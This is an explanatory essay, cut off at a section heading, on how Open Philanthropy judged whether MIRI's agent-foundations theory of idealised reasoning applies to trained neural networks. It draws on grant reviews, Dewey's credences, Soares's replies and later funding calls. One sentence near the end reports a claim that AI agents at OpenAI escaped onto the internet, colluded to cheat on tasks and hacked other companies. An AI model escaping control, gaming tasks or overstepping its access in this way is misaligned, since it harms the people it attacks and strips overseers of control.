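# How Open Philanthropy judged whether alignment theory bears on deep learning

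## Background: the funder, the theory and the public record

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation and a leading funder of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI systems, but some is alignment theory, meaning mathematical or conceptual work that mainly produces definitions, arguments or proofs. The leading AI systems of the past decade were built by training neural networks on data. From 2016 onward, Open Philanthropy's staff had to decide whether people could learn much about systems built this way from alignment theory.

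### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of the organisation's history its employees worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, finding grants for the foundation to fund. Coefficient Giving (2025) put total funding at more than $4 billion across all causes, from malaria vaccines to housing policy, and dated its first work on AI safety to 2015. Its work with other donors began in earnest only in 2024, so when the staff first judged alignment theory, the money they were directing came mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz.

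Open Philanthropy's funding mattered a good deal to the theorists. The best-known group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and ran on about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's research was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other work Open Philanthropy could support. Its 2016 grant of $500,000 was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and a larger grant it considered would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

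Theorists now have more funders to apply to. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies alongside Moskovitz as funders of the field.

### How a trained network comes about

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A programmer who wants to filter junk mail might write a rule that discards any message containing a certain phrase. Anyone who wonders why a message vanished can then look up the rule.

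A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, combines the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with many examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next. Developers usually add a later round of training in which human ratings help determine what counts as a good answer.

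The designers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the weights. The method the finished network uses to reach its answers is spread across a huge number of weights, sometimes many billions, and nobody wrote it down. Researchers who want to know the method have to work it out afterwards, much as a biologist works out what an organ does.

### What MIRI studied instead

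MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, is about idealised reasoning and decision-making. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, motivate it with an example from circuit design. Two researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, and the program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust a system cleverer than its designers, and that somebody must also understand formally why the system should go on working outside the tests.

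They argued that such an understanding needs a precise statement of the problem the system must solve, and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement could begin at once, and they took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but the concepts of trees and backtracking let programmers judge practical shortcuts. MIRI hoped to develop similar concepts for general intelligence.

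Highly reliable agent design is the part of the programme that seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and decide. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, rank it among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. It has four topics: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision a good one, logical uncertainty, and reflection. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that few other people were working on and that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, so the work did not assume any particular way of building one. All five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 belonged to highly reliable agent design, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection.

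Logical uncertainty is doubt about something that calculation alone could settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not done the calculation would reasonably give this a probability of one in ten, but standard probability theory rules that out. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is a 7, this is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and its probability must be at least as high as that of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that the probability must be zero. The theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real person or machine does.

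Garrabrant and colleagues replace this demand with a weaker one. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability as the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, a good reasoner sets prices that no trader with limited tolerance for losses and an efficiently computable strategy can exploit for unlimited profit. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for ever more distant digits. If about a tenth of those digits are sevens, a trader who sells every share collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a share while the mispricing lasts. To meet the demand, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the demand.

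Reflection is the problem of reasoning about reasoners like oneself. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe. It cannot list everything a more capable successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be any cleverer. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor acts only on what it can prove, that it uses the same logic as the original, and that this logic proves only true things. The last step is the problem. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later showed that if such a system could prove "if this is provable here, it is true" for every statement, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the resulting dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning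 are inconsistent, while agents that extend this trust without a reason tend to put tasks off forever, since they can always do them later.

There are partial ways around this. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) describes one that Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had implemented in software. A program meant to check future versions for n rounds starts with a mathematical assumption of strength n. It can then approve a successor that can do this for n − 1 rounds, and so on.

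Neither problem involves weights, training data or error measures. Soares and Fallenstein still expected both to matter, because any agent that predicts the effects of a plan or a piece of software is reasoning about consequences it has not had time to compute. In May 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, on systems descended from present-day machine learning, but too little of that work existed for Open Philanthropy to review it thoroughly.

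### The documents

Open Philanthropy never published a single checklist for judging theory. Its tests have to come from documents written for different purposes, chiefly these:

- The 2016 grant page, on which Open Philanthropy explained why it was funding MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research.
- The reviews that Open Philanthropy published alongside it, without the reviewers' names. They cover three of the five results and come from outside academics and from technical advisers, the researchers whom the funder consulted regularly on the merit of AI research.
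- A 2017 essay by Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for risks from advanced AI, which gives Dewey's own view of highly reliable agent design.
- The 2021 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, whose full title adds "that work with deep learning systems".
- The 2025 call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), on technical AI safety research, with a separate guide to its research areas.

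The 2021 call offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years, and anyone could apply by the final deadline of January 17, 2022. It covered only futures in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. Each proposal had to fit one of four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the feedback that humans give to AI systems in training, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network), and truthful and honest AI. Applicants also had to explain how success would help prevent particular failures, such as a network that behaves well in training but pursues some other objective elsewhere. None of the four directions was specifically for theory, although under truthful AI the call invited definitions and concepts that would be useful for machine learning research. Staff members Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the section on the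 risks that motivated the call and warned that it might not represent the views of the whole organisation. In a footnote, they acknowledged that approaches without any human feedback might also be viable.

The 2025 call was much larger. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if good applications came in. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the main deadline was April 15, 2025. The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Staff starred their favourite topics and put a dagger beside those for which they set a high bar, advising anyone with a choice to pick something else.

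| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Theory appears mainly in the last two clusters. "Trust from first principles" includes a starred area on using knowledge of a network's internals to estimate how often it will do something rare and terrible. It also includes an unmarked area on inductive biases, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The daggered areas under "alternative approaches" are conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. Conceptual work includes foundational research on the nature of agency, the topic in the call closest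 to MIRI's old programme. The guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains the dagger on conceptual work by saying that the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable, and that the staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. The call also describes the whole list as biased towards areas that the grant evaluators knew.

These documents differ in how directly they show Open Philanthropy's test for whether theory was relevant. The 2016 page gives the staff's conclusions about MIRI's research but not the detailed reasoning, which they planned to add later. The published reviews supply some of that reasoning, because the form for technical advisers included a question about how each paper might turn out to be relevant, or irrelevant, to the safety of future machine learning systems. Dewey's essay gives one person's reasons. The 2021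 call mostly describes what to propose, so readers can only infer a test of theory from what it invited and what it left out. The 2025 guide comes closest to written rules, with eligibility criteria for many of its areas, but the criteria differ by area.

The funder's publishing practices also changed. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which Coefficient Giving says "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. The lack of an explanation in a later document is therefore weak evidence that the staff didn't have one.

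Applicability, contact with trained networks and empirical checkability are labels for considerations that recur in this record. They are not official criteria, and one label may cover remarks that different people made years apart for different reasons.

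## Would the theory apply to the AI that gets built?

A theory of AI is applicable if it would describe the systems that developers actually build, or help people design them. A theory can be true without being applicable, since a theorem about ideal reasoners holds even if nobody ever builds anything like one. An applicable theory might still add little if other research had already solved the problem it was needed for.

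Rice and Manheim distinguish between using a theory of agents to build one advanced AI that people understand and using it to predict the behaviour of any AI, including one whose workings nobody can follow. Prediction is much harder, because the theory has to let us understand and predict every system, while building requires this for only one. Trained networks are the hard case, because a theorist who wants to understand them doesn't get to choose the system. A theory that only helps people build another kind of system matters if someone can persuade developers to build it.

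### The 2016 consensus and its condition

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reported "a strong consensus" among its technical advisers that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if somebody develops transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The funder used "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

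The advisers agreed about what would follow if such AI arrived by 2036. They did not estimate how likely that was, so the consensus could have included advisers who thought it unlikely. They took a milder view of the general case, mostly doubting that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks, though some thought solutions would help and would be hard to find. The staff concluded that the agenda had limited potential compared with other research they might fund, and called that conclusion "particularly tentative".

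The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time researchers will have to move away from their present methods, and the more it will resemble the systems they already have.

### What the advisers expected AI to be like

The reasons for the consensus are clearest in the reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on software that approves its own successors for a limited number of rounds. One adviser illustrated the problem with an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

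The external reviewer, an academic, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away, and called the results an important milestone towards formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves. But external reviewers were not judging applicability. Nick Beckstead, the grant's lead investigator, had explained the roles in an email that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). External reviewers would judge the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and their significance for understanding reasoning. Only the technical advisers would judge how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

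Two advisers reviewed the paper in the collection that Open Philanthropy published. One expected future AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners", which rely on rules of thumb and use logic when it is useful. Such a system would not need to base everything it does on proofs, so it would not run into Löb's theorem each time it considered a successor. This adviser thought the problem would matter only if AI developed very differently from how it is developing now, and that there would then probably be more time to deal with it and easier ways around it. A designer could settle for a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement, or let the system improve one component at a time as long as each kept certain weak properties. The adviser rated the work "less promising than usual".

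The other adviser said that people come to trust their own reasoning mostly by seeing how well it has served them. An AI that reasoned with probabilities could use the same kind of evidence about itself, so it would probably not face this obstacle. Given the recent history of AI, the adviser also doubted that people would ever have such a principled understanding of practical systems. People would more likely train systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable those systems were.

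But this second review was more favorable. The adviser could imagine people proving strong claims about an AI that still had wide freedom of action, and logical reasoning turning out to be a good analogy for whatever practical systems do. The adviser found the paper's assumptions moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if they held. The overall rating was "fairly typical". The two reviewers had nearly the same picture of future AI but gave different ratings because one thought the work would be more valuable in the future that both considered unlikely.

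The same condition appears in the adviser's review of "Inductive Coherence", one of the papers on logical uncertainty. When asked how the work might prove relevant, the adviser listed the possibility that AI systems would be radically different from those that deep reinforcement learning (training a network through rewards) would naturally produce.

### Dewey's argument

Daniel Dewey's 2017 essay gives the fullest reasoning on applicability by anyone on the funder's staff. Dewey, his colleagues and the advisers had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed cases for highly reliable agent design. None of the drafts seemed to capture MIRI's views well or persuaded the staff. He fell back on a simpler case, in wording that he credited to himself and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director:

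1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to step in once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. The right way to avoid catastrophe is therefore to understand deeply what one is building, starting with such a description.

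Dewey compared the research to basic science, in which people such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing worked on problems because the lack of an explanation bothered them, and found truths that nobody could have predicted. This case for the research does not depend on a list of failures that particular theorems would prevent.

He accepted much of it. He agreed that advanced AI would probably have a huge impact, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of a system that made them confident it was aligned. He also shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with existing ideals such as AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it does not account for a real AI being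 part of the world it reasons about.

Dewey disagreed with MIRI about whether highly reliable agent design would supply the missing description. He called its method "complete axiomatic". Researchers look for axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, and choose them because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He had four doubts about applying the results.

- He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI came close to what MIRI wanted and did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.
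- Relating the leading AI systems of the day to such descriptions looked extremely difficult. Researchers who had tried it with machine learning had generally learned less than those who used other theory or experiments.
- The descriptions might demand too much computation. Developers would then need approximations, which might lose most of the properties that made the original attractive.
- The concepts might not match. One can perhaps describe a network that learns to predict its future inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction inside AIXI. But that description may be no help to someone who wants to know how the network works or how it might fail.

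The two doubts about track record carry more weight than the others, and Dewey presented them that way. He offered the points about computation and concepts as plausible, and admitted he had gathered no evidence on whether good approximations exist. He said that an attempt to use such a description on a real system would be most likely to change his mind. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might play a similar role, but that MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration.

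His other main argument was that the theory might not be needed, because he thought another approach, learning to reason from humans, had a better chance. In ordinary machine learning, a system develops its ways of making decisions as a by-product of learning something else, such as how to earn a high reward. Dewey's alternative was to train the reasoning directly, so that it matched human demonstrations or won human approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Developers could also train it to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting.

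Dewey drew heavily here on Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, who argued that an AI system could be aligned without understanding exactly what people want. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would disapprove of being killed. Even a system that is somewhat mistaken about what its user wants will tend to ask the user and avoid manipulation, so it can correct the mistake. Dewey thought MIRI's approach left less room for error, because researchers would have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built anything.

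Dewey saw weaknesses in the alternative too. Learned rules of reasoning might make a system far more capable than a person much harder to align, and some parts of MIRI's work, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability. Very little research existed on either point. One commenter on the essay objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Dewey granted that the objection had some merit, but said he still found the reasons for Christiano's optimism easier to follow than MIRI's.

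### From 25% to 10%

Dewey attached credences, or degrees of belief, to several of these claims. They are easy to misread because each belongs to a different claim.

| Credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| 25%, with a question mark | Highly reliable agent design will be applicable to advanced AI |
| About 20% | If the research matured, and people did little other alignment research, it would significantly help in building aligned AI |
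| 75%, with a question mark | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising |
| About 10% | The research would be very helpful, once other alignment research is taken into account |

Dewey put the chance that the theory would both apply and be needed at 10%, and called that the credence that mattered for decisions. His figure is higher than multiplying the two chances would give. If the theory had a 25% chance of applying and a 25% chance of being needed, the product would be about 6%. Starting from 20% instead would give 5%.

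He put the chance that the theory would be "applicable" at 25% and the chance that it would be "significantly helpful" at 20%. The lower figure also takes into account that few AI researchers championed the work. If a theory has to apply in order to help, the two figures imply that he thought an applicable theory had about an 80% chance of helping.

The next step halves the figure from 20% to 10%, whereas multiplying by 25% would have reduced it to 5%. One reason may be that Dewey was 75% confident that other research looked more promising, which is a weaker claim than saying it would leave the theory with nothing to contribute. If the theory kept its full value when other research was not more promising, and a third of its value when it was, the result would be 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3), or exactly 10%. Dewey did not do this calculation, but it shows that his numbers can be consistent.

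The two questions are also connected. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the chance that advanced AI would look unlike the systems of 2017, and learning from humans was attractive partly because it suited those systems. MIRI's theory therefore applies, to some extent, in the same futures where learning from humans does badly. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent will underrate the theory.

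### Soares's replies

Soares answered the reviewers in 2016 and then replied to Dewey in the comments under the essay. He hardly disagreed with them about what future AI would be like. He wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and he saw no dispute over whether people would, by default, have a principled understanding of the first systems smarter than themselves. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Its researchers imagined trying to design an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles that remained even then. One was trouble with self-reference, which they treated as a symptom of something basic they did not understand.

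Soares replied to the adviser who expected heuristic reasoners that heuristics have to approximate something, and if that thing would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He added that the paradoxes also affect systems that aren't built on logic. For example, a program that reads a predictor's forecast of its next action and then does the opposite will make any forecast wrong, whether the predictor uses proof, statistics or rules of thumb.

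This shows that a reasoner can't escape every problem of self-reference by being informal, but it is less convincing as an argument that the theory would apply to a trained network. Soares was considering people who set out to design heuristics that can reason about themselves, and nobody designs the heuristics in a trained network. Knowing which kinds of self-reference are reliable would help the network's developers only if they could also recognise which kinds it uses, which is the harder, predictive task that Rice and Manheim describe. Soares also agreed with the other adviser that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not have the same difficulty, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and he regarded logical induction as a recent success in doing so.

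His deeper reply was that the advisers treated the future of AI as more fixed than it was. He thought basic research could change which kind of transformative AI came first, with a shift as large as the one from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. If so, a theory that didn't fit present systems might still fit the ones that mattered, because it would have helped researchers build them. He thought such a shift was needed because he was much more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable systems without understanding how they reason. He expected most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to come from these two disagreements, over how hard alignment is without theory and how much theory can change the kind of AI that gets built.

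Soares answered Dewey's complaint that complete descriptions had no record of use by citing better precedents than AIXI. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. Bayes, Shannon and Turing had supplied basic theory that later researchers used to judge which tools suited a problem, and machine learning researchers still justified their methods in Bayesian terms. He hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way.

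These are good precedents for basic theory in general, but they give less support to the programme Dewey was judging, which aimed at a complete account of how an AI should reason. Bayes's rule specifies how to revise a probability given new evidence, but not where the first probabilities come from or what to do with the results. Shannon's analysis of chess helped because programmers then wrote the search themselves. A precedent that addressed Dewey's doubt more directly would be a theory that explained a system nobody had written.

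Soares also adjusted the premise about minor mistakes, since he did not expect every flaw in an advanced AI to end in catastrophe. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that the system didn't work, or that the team could see it was misaligned but couldn't fix it in time. The mistakes that worried him were small decisions early in a design that make everything afterwards harder. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. The comparison explains why he wanted the theory early, but it assumes that people make the important design decisions knowingly, as the designers of C did.

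### MIRI tries to change what gets built

In 2017 MIRI acted on the idea of steering the field by starting a largely private programme. Its aims included new foundations for AI that would be practical to build and easier to align. Soares said the part that most excited him was an attempt to do without gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The programme was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations and involved far more engineering.

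In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that MIRI's main research program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow, given how soon he thought very capable AI might come. His opinion of other groups' alignment proposals had not improved. Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, and that year produced infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

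Trained networks then progressed faster than some at MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the staff more pessimistic. They now found it more plausible that building AI capable of destroying the world would take few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, well within the advisers' 20-year window. Bourgon said that policy and communications would probably now come ahead of research.

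In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, and that the team's members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. That December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. By autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing memos on AI governance and running a channel for AI news and analysis.

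MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme for lack of time. They did not say the theory was unsuited to trained networks, and Soares still believed alignment needed something like it. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he granted that leading researchers now built enormous networks without trying to understand minds, and that this would probably remain the fastest way to build more powerful systems. But he thought that without a science of artificial minds, the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people were "quite dim".

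Soares no longer expected theory to arrive in time by default. He argued that the understanding that helps people align a system also helps them make it more capable, and that the gains in capability will probably come first. He thought regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from false ones. Even a good theory would have to work on the first attempt that mattered, in circumstances that no laboratory test could fully reproduce. Dewey had treated a poor fit between MIRI's theory and trained networks as a reason to prefer other research, but Soares now took the lack of any adequate theory of those networks as a reason to stop building them and look for another route.

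### The condition in late 2026

Ten of the 20 years have passed, and the part of the condition about method is nearly settled, because the most capable AI systems are trained networks. In November 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

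The episode fits the advisers' picture fairly well. Claude is a trained network that used formal logic because the task required it, and it did not need to prove anything about its successors. It is not one of MIRI's theorem-proving agents, though someone who knew only that an AI had written millions of lines of checked proof might have guessed that it was.

The date is less certain, since AI has to change the world to count as transformative, not just be capable of doing so. But the evidence suggests a date well before 2036. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

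Some researchers still expect the decisive advance to come from something other than today's networks. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, holds that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that differs from large language models and is more powerful. He regards AI built on that algorithm as the main threat. If he is right, today's networks are a poor guide to the systems that will matter most. But such an AI would still learn, and agent foundations would have to explain what it had learned, much as with a trained network.

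The advisers' forecast about the kind of AI that would be built has therefore done well, but Soares made the same forecast in 2016. They disagreed about what should follow from it, so its success doesn't show who was right.

This bears on Dewey's 25%, because much of that figure came from the possibility of AI unlike today's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had given such AI a 40% chance and the theory an even chance of applying to it. That would account for 20 of the 25 percentage points. The other five would come from the 60% chance that AI stays much as it was, so the theory would have only about an 8% chance of applying in that case. Someone who reasoned as Dewey did should now think the theory less likely to apply than he did in 2017.

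It is harder to tell whether the advisers were right that the theory would be of little use. Dewey's 20% estimate concerned a mature theory, and highly reliable agent design never became one. MIRI ran short of time, as one would expect if advanced AI came quickly, whether or not the theory could eventually have described trained networks. The history supports a practical version of the advisers' view, that this kind of research was unlikely to be ready to use in time.

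Companies now train language models on human writing and human ratings. This is close to the learning from humans that Dewey proposed, although the ratings often reward the answer and he wanted people to endorse the reasoning as well. Unlike agent foundations, the approach has proved applicable, but it has not made the resulting systems reliably do what their developers intend. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that AI agents at OpenAI escaped in May 2026, got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and by July were hacking other companies.

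## Contact with trained networks

Applicability is a forecast, because it depends on the AI that people will build. Contact with trained networks is easier to judge, since the networks already exist and anyone can hold a theory up against them. It comes in three grades:

- The theory is about networks. Its definitions or theorems mention weights, layers, training data or something else that a network has.
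- Its assumptions hold. What the theorems take for granted is true, or close to true, of networks that people really train.
- Somebody has tried it, by checking one of its predictions on a real network or by using a method that came out of it.

Somebody might prove that a network always settles on the smoothest curve through its data if it trains slowly enough. This theorem is about networks from the start, but its assumptions hold in practice only if people train networks that slowly. Training a network on a few points and looking at the curve would count as trying it. A theory can also skip a grade of contact, since an idea from statistics that never mentions networks may still lead to a method that works on them.

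The table sorts Open Philanthropy's documents by grades that Open Philanthropy itself never set out. The 2016 entries describe what reviewers looked for, and the later ones describe what applicants had to offer.

| Document | Must it be about networks? | Must its assumptions hold? | Must somebody try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 reviews | No | Advisers weighed this | One adviser wanted it |
| 2021 call | Yes | No rule | Likely, but no rule |
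| 2025 guide, inductive biases | Yes | Yes, in the main | Yes |
| 2025 guide, transparent architectures | Yes | No rule | Yes, on a small language model |
| 2025 guide, nature of agency | No | No rule | Preferably |

### Studying a real system

In 2016 Open Philanthropy treated contact with trained networks as more of an intuition than a rule. Its grant page said that safety research seemed most promising when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research", meaning research aimed at making AI more capable. This was a parenthetical explanation of why the staff guessed that safety researchers would do more good at the top AI labs than elsewhere. It concerned where people work and didn't restrict what a theory may assume. It counted slightly in MIRI's favour, because the staff didn't expect MIRI to draw many researchers away from those labs. MIRI (2016) noted that Open Philanthropy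 had also stated an interest in work related to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on machine learning that four of the technical advisers had helped to write.

One adviser gave an argument for this intuition in a review of "Inductive Coherence" that Open Philanthropy published. The paper sets a standard for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. The adviser agreed that pathological reasoning in a powerful AI could be extremely dangerous, and that a simplified setting was a natural place to study it. But the adviser thought that stronger results of the same kind "would easily fall out of studying a real system".

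The example was AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March. AlphaGo combines trained networks with a search through possible moves. The comparison goes like this:

1. AlphaGo gives each board position a probability that it can win from there. Whether a position is winnable follows from the rules of Go, so the claim resembles a mathematical statement that would take too long to check.
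2. Suppose AlphaGo can move from position s1 to position s2. If it can force a win from s2, it can force one from s1, by making that move. The probability for s1 should therefore be at least as high as the one for s2. This is the law that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) when A implies B, applied to Go.
3. A network can break the law, for instance by putting s2 at 70% and s1 at 60%. A search one move ahead from s1 will come across s2 and expose the mistake.
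4. With an unlimited search, AlphaGo would play perfectly, like Shannon's ideal chess player. It would also do so with a perfectly flexible network and unlimited training.
5. A theorist can then ask what happens as the search and the network grow together. The adviser was "fairly certain" that the probabilities would become steadily more coherent, in a much stronger sense than the paper had proved.

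The adviser didn't prove the last step, and the comparison makes the real system look better than it should in two ways. If the 60% is AlphaGo's chance of winning with its own imperfect play, it breaks no coherence law, because AlphaGo might fail to pick the best move. So coherence applies only to a slightly idealised version of AlphaGo. Go is also an easier problem, which partly explains why the results come more easily for it. The game is finite, so a long enough search settles every position, whereas no search can settle every statement of arithmetic.

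The adviser cared less about perfect play in the limit than about whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and saw double Q-learning as the model of good research on that question. Ordinary Q-learning trains a system through rewards. The system keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After acting, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate among the actions now available.

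Taking the highest estimate tends to overstate an action's value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 unless both are −1, so it is +1 three times in four and averages 0.5. With ten actions, the average is almost 1. The system then uses this inflated figure to revise its estimate for the previous action, so the overestimate spreads to earlier actions.

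Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors. One set picks the action that looks best, and the other supplies its value. In the example, the second set's error is as likely to be −1 as +1 whichever action the first set picked, so the average is zero, the correct value. The adviser noted that researchers had since applied the method to deep reinforcement learning, where it improved performance. The adviser saw the fix as relevant to safety because a reasoning system with the original flaw might be systematically overconfident.

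The flaw comes from the statistics of picking a maximum, so it affects Q-learning with or without a network. Double Q-learning was attractive because it started from a method people used and led to a change they could try. The adviser was therefore not asking for less theory, or for theory about networks in particular.

Soares agreed that this was a good area to work on. But he thought the machine learning community was well placed to do that work, so MIRI would contribute more on problems the community was unlikely to take up. He told another reviewer that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit established methods, hoping that some deep ones had just been neglected and weren't especially hard.

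Soares's answer is about who should do the work, and the adviser could accept it and still think that researchers learn more from a real system. But it matters to a funder whether the work would happen anyway. Open Philanthropy partly shared Soares's view, since it questioned on the grant page whether MIRI would have much advantage in research that overlapped with standard machine learning. Double Q-learning also supports Soares's view, because machine learning researchers found the bias and fixed it without MIRI.

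### Practising on large models

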